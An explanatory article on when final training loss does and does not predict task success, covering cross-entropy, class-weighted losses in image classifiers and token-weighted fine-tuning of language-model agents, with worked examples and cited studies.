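# Does Final Training Loss Predict Task Success? Reweighted Losses, Slower Training Paths and What Training Curves Show

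## What a training loss measures and what it leaves out

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that give good outputs. Engineers define a penalty for wrong predictions, and a computer changes the parameters in many small steps, each of which should reduce the penalty slightly. The training loss is the average penalty on the training examples. People usually summarize a run by its final loss, the training loss at the end.

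People want a model to succeed at a task, such as answering a question correctly or getting a robot to open a drawer. Training loss and task success usually improve together, and much of machine learning relies on this. But one can improve without the other, mostly because of how the loss is defined.

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Post-training then adapts it to particular uses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this with example responses from people or from a stronger model, the "teacher". Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own responses and rewards the good ones. *TMS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, defines SFT as training on a fixed set of reference answers and RL as training on samples from the current model, so RL's training data changes as the model does.

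An agent is a model that acts in several steps and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. For example, it might type a command into a terminal, read the output and type another. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including its observations, reasoning and actions. A rollout is an attempt in which the model acts on its own, so its earlier actions determine what it faces later. The task success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task. Developers often fine-tune an agent on trajectories from a stronger one. They can compute a loss on those trajectories without running the agent, which is a large part of the loss's appeal.

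### Cross-entropy and its two parts

The standard loss for language models is next-token cross-entropy. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T, and a model that assigns probability p to each possible next token, it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all T positions. A correct token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing. At probability 0.5 the cost is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The model gets no credit for a near-synonym, except through whatever probability it left for the actual token.

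Held-out loss, or validation loss, is the same quantity computed on examples kept out of training. In pre-training, the corpus is often so large that the model trains on each piece of text only once or a few times, as Arora and Goyal (2023) note in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, so the two losses hardly differ. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller and training may pass over them repeatedly, so a fall in training loss during fine-tuning can be partly due to memorisation.

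In expectation, cross-entropy splits exactly into two terms:

cross-entropy = entropy of the data + KL divergence of the model from the data

Entropy is the unpredictability of the text. Many words can follow "She opened the", so even a perfect model has some loss because it can't predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss caused by the model's wrong probabilities, and it reaches zero only when they match the true ones. Arora and Goyal illustrate it with an old test sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader knows that "they" are the councilmen, so the answer to a question about who feared violence has zero entropy. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, all of which is KL divergence.

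Most of a good model's loss is the entropy of the text itself. Arora and Goyal reproduce the fitted law for the Chinchilla language models, which puts this entropy at 1.61 and adds two terms that shrink as the number of parameters and the amount of data grow. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86, of which only 0.25 is the model's error. Reducing that error by a tenth would lower the loss by 0.025, which is barely visible on a training curve. A small difference between two losses can therefore reflect a sizeable difference in error.

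The true probabilities are unknown, so nobody can tell from the data how much of the loss is the floor and how much is the KL term. The KL term cannot be estimated in general, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle*, but cross-entropy is a measurable upper bound on it. Researchers who need the floor have to infer it, with a wide margin of error. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, fitted their loss curves with a floor of 0.317 nats per byte of text (a nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm) and repeated the fits for floors from 0.260 to 0.334.

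### When two losses are comparable

When two models are evaluated on the same text, the entropy term is the same for both, so the difference between their losses equals the difference in model error. On different texts, the entropy terms can differ, and the model with the lower loss may have the larger error. For example, a model that correctly assigns a probability of 0.5 to each side of a fair coin has a loss of 0.69. A model that assigns heads a probability of 0.8 when the coin always lands heads has a loss of only 0.22, even though its predictions can still improve and the first model's cannot. The same problem arises when comparing agents fine-tuned on trajectories from different teachers, since a teacher with formulaic habits is easier to predict.

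For per-token losses to be comparable, the texts must also be cut into the same tokens. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of ln V, so a smaller vocabulary gives a lower loss even without any learning. The common remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for bits per byte as the loss per token times the number of tokens per byte, divided by ln 2.

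Measuring loss in bits per byte is only a partial fix. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and varied only the vocabulary. Accuracy stayed at 22.95%, while loss on the correct answers ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte. The result was similar but less extreme for trained models. Across models with 85 different tokenizers, all trained on the same documents in the same order, the correlation between bits per byte and score was −0.30 on a set of mathematics problems and +0.02 on a grammar test. A strong link would have put both close to −1. Noise in the released scores weakens any correlation, but the grammar scores were the least noisy of the four sets examined and had the weakest correlation.

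Finally, two losses are comparable only if they use the same weights. A reweighted loss multiplies the penalty on some examples, steps or tokens, which changes the scale of the loss and may also change which model has the lowest loss. A mask has the same effect because it is a weight of zero. Standard SFT on agent trajectories masks the observations, so the loss averages only over what the agent wrote. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) describes a variant that removes this mask and trains the model to predict the terminal's output as well. Both set-ups use the same trajectories, but their average losses cover different tokens and can't be compared directly. Comparing the models requires scoring both after training with the same weights.

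### The correct history and the model's own

The loss at token 50 measures the model's prediction given the correct first 49 tokens, regardless of what the model would have written there. In a rollout, the input is the model's own earlier output, including its mistakes and whatever they led to. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes the two modes as "teacher forcing" and "autoregressive inference". An older name for the mismatch is exposure bias, which *Generalization in Generation* (2019) describes as a concern that the model never learns to handle its own predictions.

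The gap is wider for agents, because their actions change the world as well as the text. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes that a model trained on an expert's states and actions never sees the consequences of other actions. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the same problem with learning from a teacher's outputs. The student practises in situations that the teacher tends to reach, which may differ from those the student will reach. Small errors can then accumulate over a rollout while the loss on the expert's trajectories stays low.

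A model can also fail because of a single difficult token. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task that shows this. The model receives a shuffled list of connections that form a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a centre, and must write the path from the centre to a goal at the tip of one arm. Given the correct path so far, the model can find almost every node by looking up the previous node and copying its neighbour. Only the first step requires knowing which arm leads to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on up to 200,000 such graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the path about as often as if they had chosen an arm at random. Nearly all of them had learned the easier steps, though, and followed an arm to its end when the researchers forced a random first step.

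A held-out loss would have shown this failure, at least to someone who looked at the first node separately. Training the models to write the path backwards made the task learnable, since only one route leads from the goal to the centre. Reversing the path kept the answer's content the same but changed which tokens the models could infer from the correct preceding ones.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, explains that SFT loss measures whether a model can continue a correct answer, while RL tests whether it can produce one. In Verma's example, a model that counted objects in images improved from about 78% to 100% correct on freely generated answers after some 127 steps of RL. This was one run on an easy task, but the advice to judge a model's readiness for RL by what it generates is sound.

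### Equal averages, unequal success

Two models can have equal losses and unequal chances of success, even when the data, tokens and loss weights are the same and each token is predicted from the correct preceding tokens. Suppose a response has 100 tokens. Ninety-six are routine, such as punctuation and stock phrases, and four are decisive, such as a file name or the choice of a command.

| | Model A | Model B |
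|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of 96 routine tokens | 0.05 | 0.0875 |
| Loss on each of 4 decisive tokens | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Total loss | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Average loss | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Chance of sampling all 4 decisive tokens correctly | 0.8% | 30% |
| Average loss if decisive tokens have weight 5 | 0.248 | 0.124 |

The losses determine each model's chance of success. A token with a loss of 1.2 has a probability of exp(−1.2), or about 30%. Model A has to get four such tokens right in a row, which has a probability of exp(−4.8), or about 0.8%, so it would need about 120 attempts on average to succeed once. Model B's chance of success is exp(−1.2), or about 30%, so it would need between three and four attempts.

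Cross-entropy correctly measures how likely each of these models is to reproduce the whole response word for word. That probability is exp(−9.6), or roughly one in 15,000, for each model. The models differ in task success only when an error on a routine token is harmless and an error on a decisive token makes the task fail. In that case, Model A does worse because its accuracy is concentrated on the routine tokens. A loss with weight 5 on the decisive tokens separates the models clearly, provided that someone knows which tokens those are.

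The example assumes random sampling. If each model instead always picked its most probable token, B would get all four tokens right, because it gives each correct token a probability of 0.74, while A's result would depend on whether some wrong token had a probability above 0.30. The example also treats the reference response as the only good one. In reasoning tasks, as *RASFT* (2026) observes, an expert's solution is just one possible path, and a model may have a high loss on it but solve the problem another way.

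Real models show this pattern. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved, for a broad class of transformers (the standard design for language models), that if a model copies some endlessly extendable string with near-certainty, there are other long strings that it copies incorrectly even though its average loss on them approaches zero. They tested Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, on a row of zeros and the same row with a 1 at the end. As the rows grew longer, the probability of a correct final 1 fell sharply, while the average losses on the two strings grew closer. The measurements were noisy, but the trend matched the proof.

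For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct answer into three parts: the loss from answering with one of the listed options at all, from choosing the right option, and from spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the second part. In 49 released models, a change of tokenizer mostly affected the first part, which helps to explain why the models' losses were such poor guides to their scores.

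Outside such tests, researchers first have to identify the decisive tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) does this for long documents with LongPPL, a method that compares a reference model's loss on each token given the full text with its loss given only a short stretch of it. LongPPL selects the tokens that the full text makes clearly easier to predict, drops any that are still hard, and averages the loss over those that remain. The resulting loss is meant to measure one ability, and it depends on the reference model to identify which tokens need that ability.

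### Three questions about a training curve

Whether a run converged, whether two runs reached the same loss, and whether the two models do the same things are separate questions, but people often take an answer to one as an answer to the others.

Convergence is the point on a single loss curve after which further training barely lowers the loss. Models A and B could both have flat curves. A flat curve also doesn't show that a model has reached the entropy of the data, because the curve levels off partly as a result of the smaller step sizes that most training schedules use towards the end.

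Whether two runs reached the same loss depends on the conditions above and on chance. Runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices, end at slightly different losses, and a gap smaller than that spread means little. A larger gap in held-out loss is evidence of a difference in ability. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared a baseline with seven methods that altered the training text, using a model with 150 million parameters. All seven had lower held-out losses than the baseline and beat its average accuracy of 41.0% on five benchmarks. Loss was less reliable for ranking the seven against each other. The model with the lowest loss was not the most accurate, and a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy.

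Models with equal loss, or even equal accuracy, can still behave differently. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of five sizes with ten seeds each. Accuracy for a given size was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs whose losses had spiked during training. But the models agreed only moderately on individual questions. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, down from a peak of 0.7 early in training, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is identical answers.

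Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predicted probabilities of models from the same family, trained with different random seeds. Between roughly steps 256 and 2,000, as the models began to use context, the runs' predictions grew less alike, even though every run's loss kept falling. By the end of training, the runs agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They disagreed more on nouns and verbs, which carry most of an answer's content, and on rare tokens they were further apart than before training began. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, and bigger models in the study became similar again faster, so today's much larger systems may differ less from seed to seed.

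## Class weights in image classification: a different path to the same end

An image classifier assigns a picture a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog". Its training set often contains far more examples of some classes than of others, and some mistakes may be more harmful than others. Engineers commonly handle both problems with class weights, which are loss weights that depend on an example's correct class. For instance, they might make each pneumonia case in a set of X-rays count 99 times. In large neural networks, such weights can change the course of training a great deal but the final model very little. Whether they affect the final model depends mostly on whether it can fit all its training data.

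### When weights change the best prediction

Suppose that for an input x the correct answer is y with probability q(y|x). These probabilities need not be 0 or 1, since a blurred X-ray may be consistent both with pneumonia and with healthy lungs. If the loss weight is w(x,y) and the model predicts p(y|x), the expected loss at x is

−Σ w(x,y) · q(y|x) · ln p(y|x)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Divide each product w(x,y)q(y|x) by their total, and the results form a new probability distribution. The weighted loss is just the ordinary cross-entropy against that new distribution, times a constant. Since cross-entropy is lowest when the predictions match the distribution, the ideal prediction is

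p*(y|x) = w(x,y) · q(y|x) / Σ w(x,y′) · q(y′|x)

where the sum runs over all answers y′. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, derive the same formula for class weights.

A weight that depends only on the input cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the ideal prediction, but a weight that depends on the answer doesn't cancel. If the true probabilities of two classes are 0.7 and 0.3 and their weights are 1 and 3, the products are 0.7 and 0.9, and the ideal predictions become 0.44 and 0.56. A classifier that picks the more probable class would then pick the second class instead of the first. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia and 1 on its absence, a true probability of 1% becomes a prediction of 50%. If each class has a weight inversely proportional to its frequency, the ideal predictions are those that would be correct if all classes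 were equally common.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes standard uses for both kinds of weight. When inputs differ in frequency between training and use, but the right answer for each input stays the same, the usual weight is the ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in training. This weight depends on the input alone. If the classes change in frequency instead, the weight is the ratio of a class's frequency in use to its frequency in training, so it depends on the answer.

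### Limited capacity and finite data

The cancellation depends on the model being able to make a separate, correct prediction for every input. Suppose it has to give the same prediction for two equally common inputs, whose true probabilities of "cat" are 0.9 and 0.2. Its best single prediction is the average, 0.55. If the second input has a weight of 3, the best prediction drops to (0.9 + 3 × 0.2)/4, or about 0.38, and the model's preferred answer changes from "cat" to "not cat". The weight depends only on the input, but it still matters because the model has to compromise between the two inputs, and the weight makes errors on the second count for more.

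*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for kernel ridge regression, a curve-fitting method that covers both rigid and very flexible models. As the data grow, the fitted function approaches the model's best approximation to the true function, and the input weights determine where that approximation is most accurate. If the model can represent the true function exactly, the fitted function approaches it whatever the input weights are.

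With finite data, large weights also make training less stable, because a few examples can dominate the average. Kimura and Hino explain that the classical weights give an unbiased estimate of the loss in use, but a numerically unstable one when the sample is small. One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

Weights can also affect how much a model learns. The formula above converts unweighted predictions into weighted ones, so an engineer can train without weights and apply it afterwards. With perfect learning, this would give the same predictions as training with weights. Autor and colleagues compared the two methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, usually with a weight of 99 on one class. They judged both by the weighted loss on test pictures, although only weighted training had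 optimized that loss directly. Training without weights gave a lower average loss in all seven comparisons, including 0.749 against 0.805 for pneumonia and 0.024 against 0.033 for cats.

Autor and colleagues explain this through the gradient, the signal that determines which way the training algorithm changes the parameters. With a weight of 99, the ideal prediction is 96% for a patient whose true probability of pneumonia is 20%, and 99% for one whose true probability is 60%, so learning to distinguish the two patients barely lowers the loss. The results compare each run at its best point on the test pictures. Classification improved less than the loss did, and didn't improve at all for two of the X-ray conditions. The results still clearly show that training on a loss can make a model do worse on that loss.

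A training picture usually appears once, with one label, so in the training set that label has a probability of 1. The formula then gives a prediction of 1 for any positive class weight. So for a network large enough to fit every training label, all positive class weights have the same ideal predictions on the training set. Different class weights could still lead to different predictions on new pictures, because many networks fit the same training set perfectly.

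### The effect that fades

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested how class weights affect image classification. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The class weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. They tracked the share of test images that the network classified as dogs.

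Early in training, the share followed the weights closely. It then drifted back, and after enough epochs most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from the unweighted ones. The networks also tended to agree on individual pictures. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote among nine networks that differed only in their seeds. On average, 82% of the 17 votes agreed on a picture's label. Among individual networks with the same weights and different seeds, the average was 78%. Voting removes some of the randomness, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that changing the weights mattered more than changing the seed.

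In one variant, the researchers gave 5% of the training pictures in each class the wrong label, so the true probabilities were no longer 0 and 1 and the weights should have changed the best prediction. But the network learned the wrong labels along with the right ones, and by the end of training the weights again had little effect on its predictions.

The shares of cats and dogs began to converge only long after the networks had classified every training picture correctly. A network's predictions on new pictures can therefore keep changing substantially after its training accuracy reaches 100%. The delay was longest for extreme weights. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences had the same meaning. Practitioners typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to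 settle. Weights whose effect would eventually fade can thus matter a good deal in a run of ordinary length, which is relevant to the token weights used in fine-tuning language-model agents.

Three common ways of limiting overfitting had different effects:

- **Early stopping** ends training before the network has fully fitted its data. It preserved the effect of the weights, which was still strong at that point.
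- **L2 regularisation** adds a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. It restored part of the effect.
- **Dropout** switches off random parts of the network at each training step. It restored none, although many practitioners treat it as interchangeable with L2.

With L2 regularisation, the effect of a 10:1 weight depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to choose a penalty that would produce the intended effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the class weights' influence in a larger network, though Byrd and Lipton could not determine why.

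In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment on a smaller scale. By around epoch 230, networks trained with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 all classified about half of the test pictures as dogs. Vo also trained logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, on two interlocking crescents of points that no straight line separates. The weights still determined that model's boundary after 10,000 epochs, as expected from the argument about limited capacity.

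### Why the final boundary is the same

The later explanation relies on implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out this explanation for class weights and other example weights in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a parameter, adds up the results, and chooses the class by the sign of the total. An example's margin is the size of this total, counted as positive if the example is on the correct side of the boundary between the classes and negative if it isn't. Doubling all the parameters doubles every margin but doesn't move the boundary. So once the classifier gets every training example right, scaling up the parameters always lowers the cross-entropy, and they grow without limit during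 training.

For a large margin m, the cross-entropy on an example is close to exp(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

which is the loss of an unweighted example whose margin is smaller by ln w. For a weight of 256, that is a reduction of about 5.5. When margins are around 10, this is a large change. When they are in the thousands, it is negligible. The examples closest to the boundary then account for nearly all of the loss, and the boundary approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. This is the maximum-margin boundary, and it depends on where the examples are but not on their weights.

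Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simpler intuition. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including three copies of it, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary, though removing examples can. This fits another of Byrd and Lipton's findings. Leaving out part of one class clearly shifted the network's predictions, and weights meant to compensate for the missing examples did not shift them back.

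The weights do affect how quickly the boundary approaches its final position. Xu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the distance between the current boundary and the final one. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps, and it is lower when the heaviest weights are on the examples nearest the final boundary. This decline is so slow that the limit at step 1,000 is halved only at step 1,000,000. Any practical run may therefore end long before the boundary gets close to the common endpoint.

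The same reasoning explains the results of the three methods in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Early stopping and a strong L2 penalty keep the parameters from growing indefinitely, so the shift of ln w never becomes negligible. Dropout does not limit their size. Xu and colleagues showed that the weights do help determine the final solution when no boundary can separate the classes. Their result for neural networks is weaker than for linear classifiers. With an L2-type penalty that shrinks towards zero, certain networks that can separate their training data reach the same largest possible margin relative to the size of their parameters, whatever the weights. Two networks with equal margins can still disagree on new pictures, so the strongest evidence that real networks end up alike is still experimental.

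Wang and colleagues dispute the conclusion that class weights cannot work in networks that fit all their training data. They argue that the weights' effect fades because cross-entropy falls exponentially as margins grow. If the loss instead falls like 1/m for a large margin m, a weight of 256 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, which remains a large change however much the margins grow. They trained networks with such a loss on 5,000 cat pictures and 500 dog pictures, holding back a fifth for validation, until the networks fitted every training picture. The weights improved accuracy on a balanced test set, whereas with cross-entropy they had little effect. On the dataset with the larger gain of the two they tested, accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy.

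The effect of the weights also fades under squared loss, but in a different way. This loss penalises the squared distance between an output and its target, so the parameters need not grow forever. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) considered linear models with more parameters than training examples. Each training step changes the parameters by some combination of the training inputs. If no input is itself a combination of the others, exactly one such combination fits all the targets. The weights alter the individual steps but not that combination, so every weighted run that reaches zero error ends at the same model as the unweighted run. Zhai and colleagues proved an approximate version for very wide neural networks. Their proofs also cover weights that change during training, as long as each settles at a positive value.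 An L2 penalty makes a difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

### Four digits and three stages of learning

These results describe the end of training, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the beginning in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They used four digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, with 100 training examples of each of two digits (the majority classes) and 10 of each of the other two (the minority classes). They trained a small convolutional network with ordinary cross-entropy, and again with weights inversely proportional to class frequency.

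Without weights, the network learned in three stages. It could distinguish the two majority digits from each other by step 40, majority from minority digits by step 150, and the two minority digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, all four classes improved together, and the network had learned these distinctions by about step 70.

The ordinary training loss is a poor guide to the first of these stages. Minority examples make up only 20 of the 220, so they have 9% of the weight in the average. In the unweighted run, the loss on them rose at first while the loss on the majority fell quickly, and the average can fall throughout because the majority dominates it. Without weights, accuracy on new pictures of the minority digits also improved only after about 100 steps, much later than with weights.

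To explain the stages, Zhao and Thrampoulidis built a model simple enough to solve exactly. It gives each training example i a freely adjustable vector hᵢ in place of the features that a network would compute from the picture. The justification is that a sufficiently large network can give its training examples almost any features that lower the loss. An adjustable matrix W converts each vector into class scores, and training minimises the weighted squared distance between the scores Whᵢ and a target. With four classes, the target for an example of the first class is (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼).

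Singular value decomposition splits the table of all these targets into three independent patterns. The first distinguishes the majority classes from each other, the second distinguishes majority from minority classes, and the third distinguishes the minority classes from each other. Each pattern has a singular value σ, which measures how strongly it is present in the table. If each minority class has one example and each majority class has R, the three values are √R, √((R+1)/2) and 1, so the patterns that involve more examples are stronger.

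Training starts with parameters of a tiny size, e^(−δ). The share of a pattern that the model has learned by time t is then

a(t) = 1 / (1 + (σe^(2δ) − 1) · e^(−2σλt))

where λ is the pattern's effective weight, equal to 1 in unweighted training. This is an S-shaped curve that stays near 0, rises and levels off at 1. The rise comes when e^(−2σλt) has become small enough to offset e^(2δ), which for a very small starting size happens at about t = δ/(σλ). Measured in units of δ, the learning time is

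T = 1/(σλ)

The equation also shows why the endpoint is the same with and without weights. The weights enter only through λ, which multiplies time. They change how soon each curve rises, but every curve still levels off at 1.

For this model Zhao and Thrampoulidis used weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency. With R = 10, they are 1.05 for majority examples and 3.32 for minority examples. These are also the values of λ for the patterns within the majority and within the minority. For the pattern that distinguishes the two groups, λ is the average weight over all examples, or 1.25. The learning times follow directly:

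| What the model learns to distinguish | σ | No weights | Square-root weights | Square-root weights, scaled to average 1 | Inverse-frequency weights, scaled to average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority classes from each other | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Majority from minority classes | 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| The minority classes from each other | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

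With the weights as published, the model learns everything sooner, including the majority classes. Part of this gain comes from the weights averaging 1.25, which enlarges the whole loss and has the same effect as taking larger training steps. Scaling the weights to average 1 removes that advantage. The model then learns the majority distinction about 20% later than without weights, at 0.38 rather than 0.32, but learns the minority distinction in well under half the time. It learns to distinguish majority from minority classes at the same time as without weights. It learns the last pattern at 0.43 instead of 1.00.

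The benefit grows with the imbalance. Without weights, the model takes √R times as long to learn the last pattern as the first, which is a factor of 10 when R is 100. With the square-root weights, the factor stays below √2 (about 1.41) for any R.

The square root matters because a class with n examples contributes a pattern whose strength grows like √n, and a weight that falls like 1/√n cancels that growth exactly. The final column of the table applies the same formula to full inverse-frequency weights, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis used in the MNIST experiment. These weights overcorrect in the small model, which learns the minority distinction first. The real network learned the classes at a more even pace, so the model explains why weights change the order of learning but is not a reliable guide to the best weights for a given network. The mismatch may be due to the optimiser, since the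 network trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, and the theory assumes plain gradient descent.

Other experiments also favour the square root, and show that the choice of optimiser matters. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) compares square-root and full inverse-frequency weights on four problems, and measures success by the unweighted loss. With stochastic gradient descent, which uses the same step size for all parameters, square-root weights consistently gave better results than no weights, mainly because of progress on rare classes. Full inverse-frequency weights failed to help on some problems. Adding weights to Adam did not improve its results. In these experiments, a reweighted loss could lower the unweighted loss faster, but only with an optimiser that was slow on rare classes without weights.

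### What the small model leaves out

With squared loss, the small model has a definite endpoint, which it approaches quickly once it has learned the last pattern. With cross-entropy, which the MNIST network and most classifiers use, the parameters keep growing, and the effect of the class weights may take a very long time to disappear. The exact solution also assumes starting parameters that already line up with the three patterns, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis found similar curves from small random starting values.

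The model also leaves out the pictures themselves, which is a larger omission. Because every training example has its own free vector, the model cannot process a new picture. Its equations describe only how training data are learned, so they cannot show whether learning the minority classes earlier leads to better predictions on new examples. The model also treats all classes as equally hard, which they are not in practice. When 0 and 1 were the minority digits and 2 and 3 the majority, the weighted network classified the minority correctly almost from the start. With the pairs swapped, it learned the minority later, probably because 2 and 3 are harder to tell apart. The weights sped up minority learning in every combination the researchers tried, but by amounts that class frequencies alone would not predict.

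## Token and step weights in the fine-tuning of language-model agents

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives the same weight to every token the agent wrote in a trajectory. Most of these tokens are routine, such as field names, brackets, stock phrases and tool names copied from the previous line. Several research groups have therefore given larger loss weights to the tokens or steps they consider decisive. Fine-tuning usually lasts only a few passes over the data, so it ends long before these weights would lose their effect, as class weights did in Byrd and Lipton's image classifiers.

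When a model trained with a weighted loss completes more tasks than one trained without weights, its unweighted loss may be lower, similar or even higher. Scoring both models with the same unweighted loss would show which, but few studies of agents have done this and also trained the models with several seeds.

### Separating reasoning from boilerplate

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, divided the tokens of an agent's responses into two groups. Boilerplate tokens recur from one response to the next. They include labels such as "Thought:" and "Action:", brackets, and connecting phrases such as "Based on the user's request". Reasoning tokens depend on the particular request. A regular expression, which is a text-matching pattern, can find the labels and brackets, but the wording of connecting phrases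 varies too much. Ye and colleagues used a shuffling test instead:

1. Take 1% of the training examples and reassign their responses at random, so that a question about the weather may be followed by a response about music.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these mismatched pairs. The copy can learn phrases that many responses share, but the request no longer helps it to predict the rest.
3. Compute the loss on each token of the real training data under the copy and under the original model. If the copy's loss is higher, the token counts as reasoning. Otherwise it counts as boilerplate.

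In a response about smartphones, for example, the agent mentioned the function "smart_phones_for_amazon_api_v2". The test labelled only "smart_phones" as reasoning, probably because the rest appears in many function names. When the agent repeated the name in the "Action" field, the test labelled all of it as boilerplate, since the agent only had to copy it. A rule that gave extra weight to every token of a tool call would therefore give extra weight to some copied tokens.

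Ye and colleagues checked the test on formatting tokens, which are clearly boilerplate, and found error rates of 0.82% and 2.62% on two datasets. This check is one-sided because a method that labelled every token as boilerplate would make no errors on it. For reasoning tokens, the evidence is worked examples and training results.

The training loss combines the losses L_b on boilerplate and L_r on reasoning:

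L = ω_b · L_b + ω_r · L_r

ω_r = exp(L_r/τ) / (exp(L_b/τ) + exp(L_r/τ)), and ω_b = 1 − ω_r

This is a softmax, a standard way to turn numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The group with the higher loss gets the larger weight, and a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. Suppose boilerplate contributes 0.2 to the loss and reasoning contributes 0.8. The weights are then 0.35 and 0.65 with τ = 1, and 0.23 and 0.77 with τ = 0.5. If the reasoning loss later falls to 0.3, the weights at τ = 1 become 0.48 and 0.52, so training is almost unweighted.

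In the example with τ = 1, the weighted loss is 0.59, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens is 1.0. Since a token's group depends on the token itself as well as its context, these weights can shift the ideal predictions, as class weights do.

The training set had 22,993 examples from ToolBench and 5,000 from APIGen, two collections of tool-use tasks, and 93,481 general conversations, which Ye and colleagues left unweighted. They tested the models on two benchmarks that resemble the training tasks (StableToolBench and BFCL) and two that do not (T-eval and Nexus). For LLaMA3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the scores were:

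| Training method | StableToolBench | BFCL | T-eval | Nexus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 43.1 | 85.9 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 52.5 |
| Shuffling test, softmax weights | 50.1 | 87.6 | 71.8 | 27.8 | 59.3 |
| Shuffling test, fixed weights | 47.0 | 87.2 | 68.8 | 28.7 | 57.9 |
| Regular expressions, softmax weights | 41.2 | 83.8 | 61.1 | 12.4 | 49.6 |
| Regular expressions, fixed weights | 36.2 | 81.0 | 54.3 | 6.5 | 44.5 |
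| Rho-1 | 24.5 | 82.9 | 68.4 | 19.0 | 48.7 |

About half of the 6.8-point gain in the average came from Nexus, which tests nested tool calls. With the newer LLaMA3.1-8B, the average rose from 55.4 to 60.0, and Nexus accounted for two thirds of that gain.

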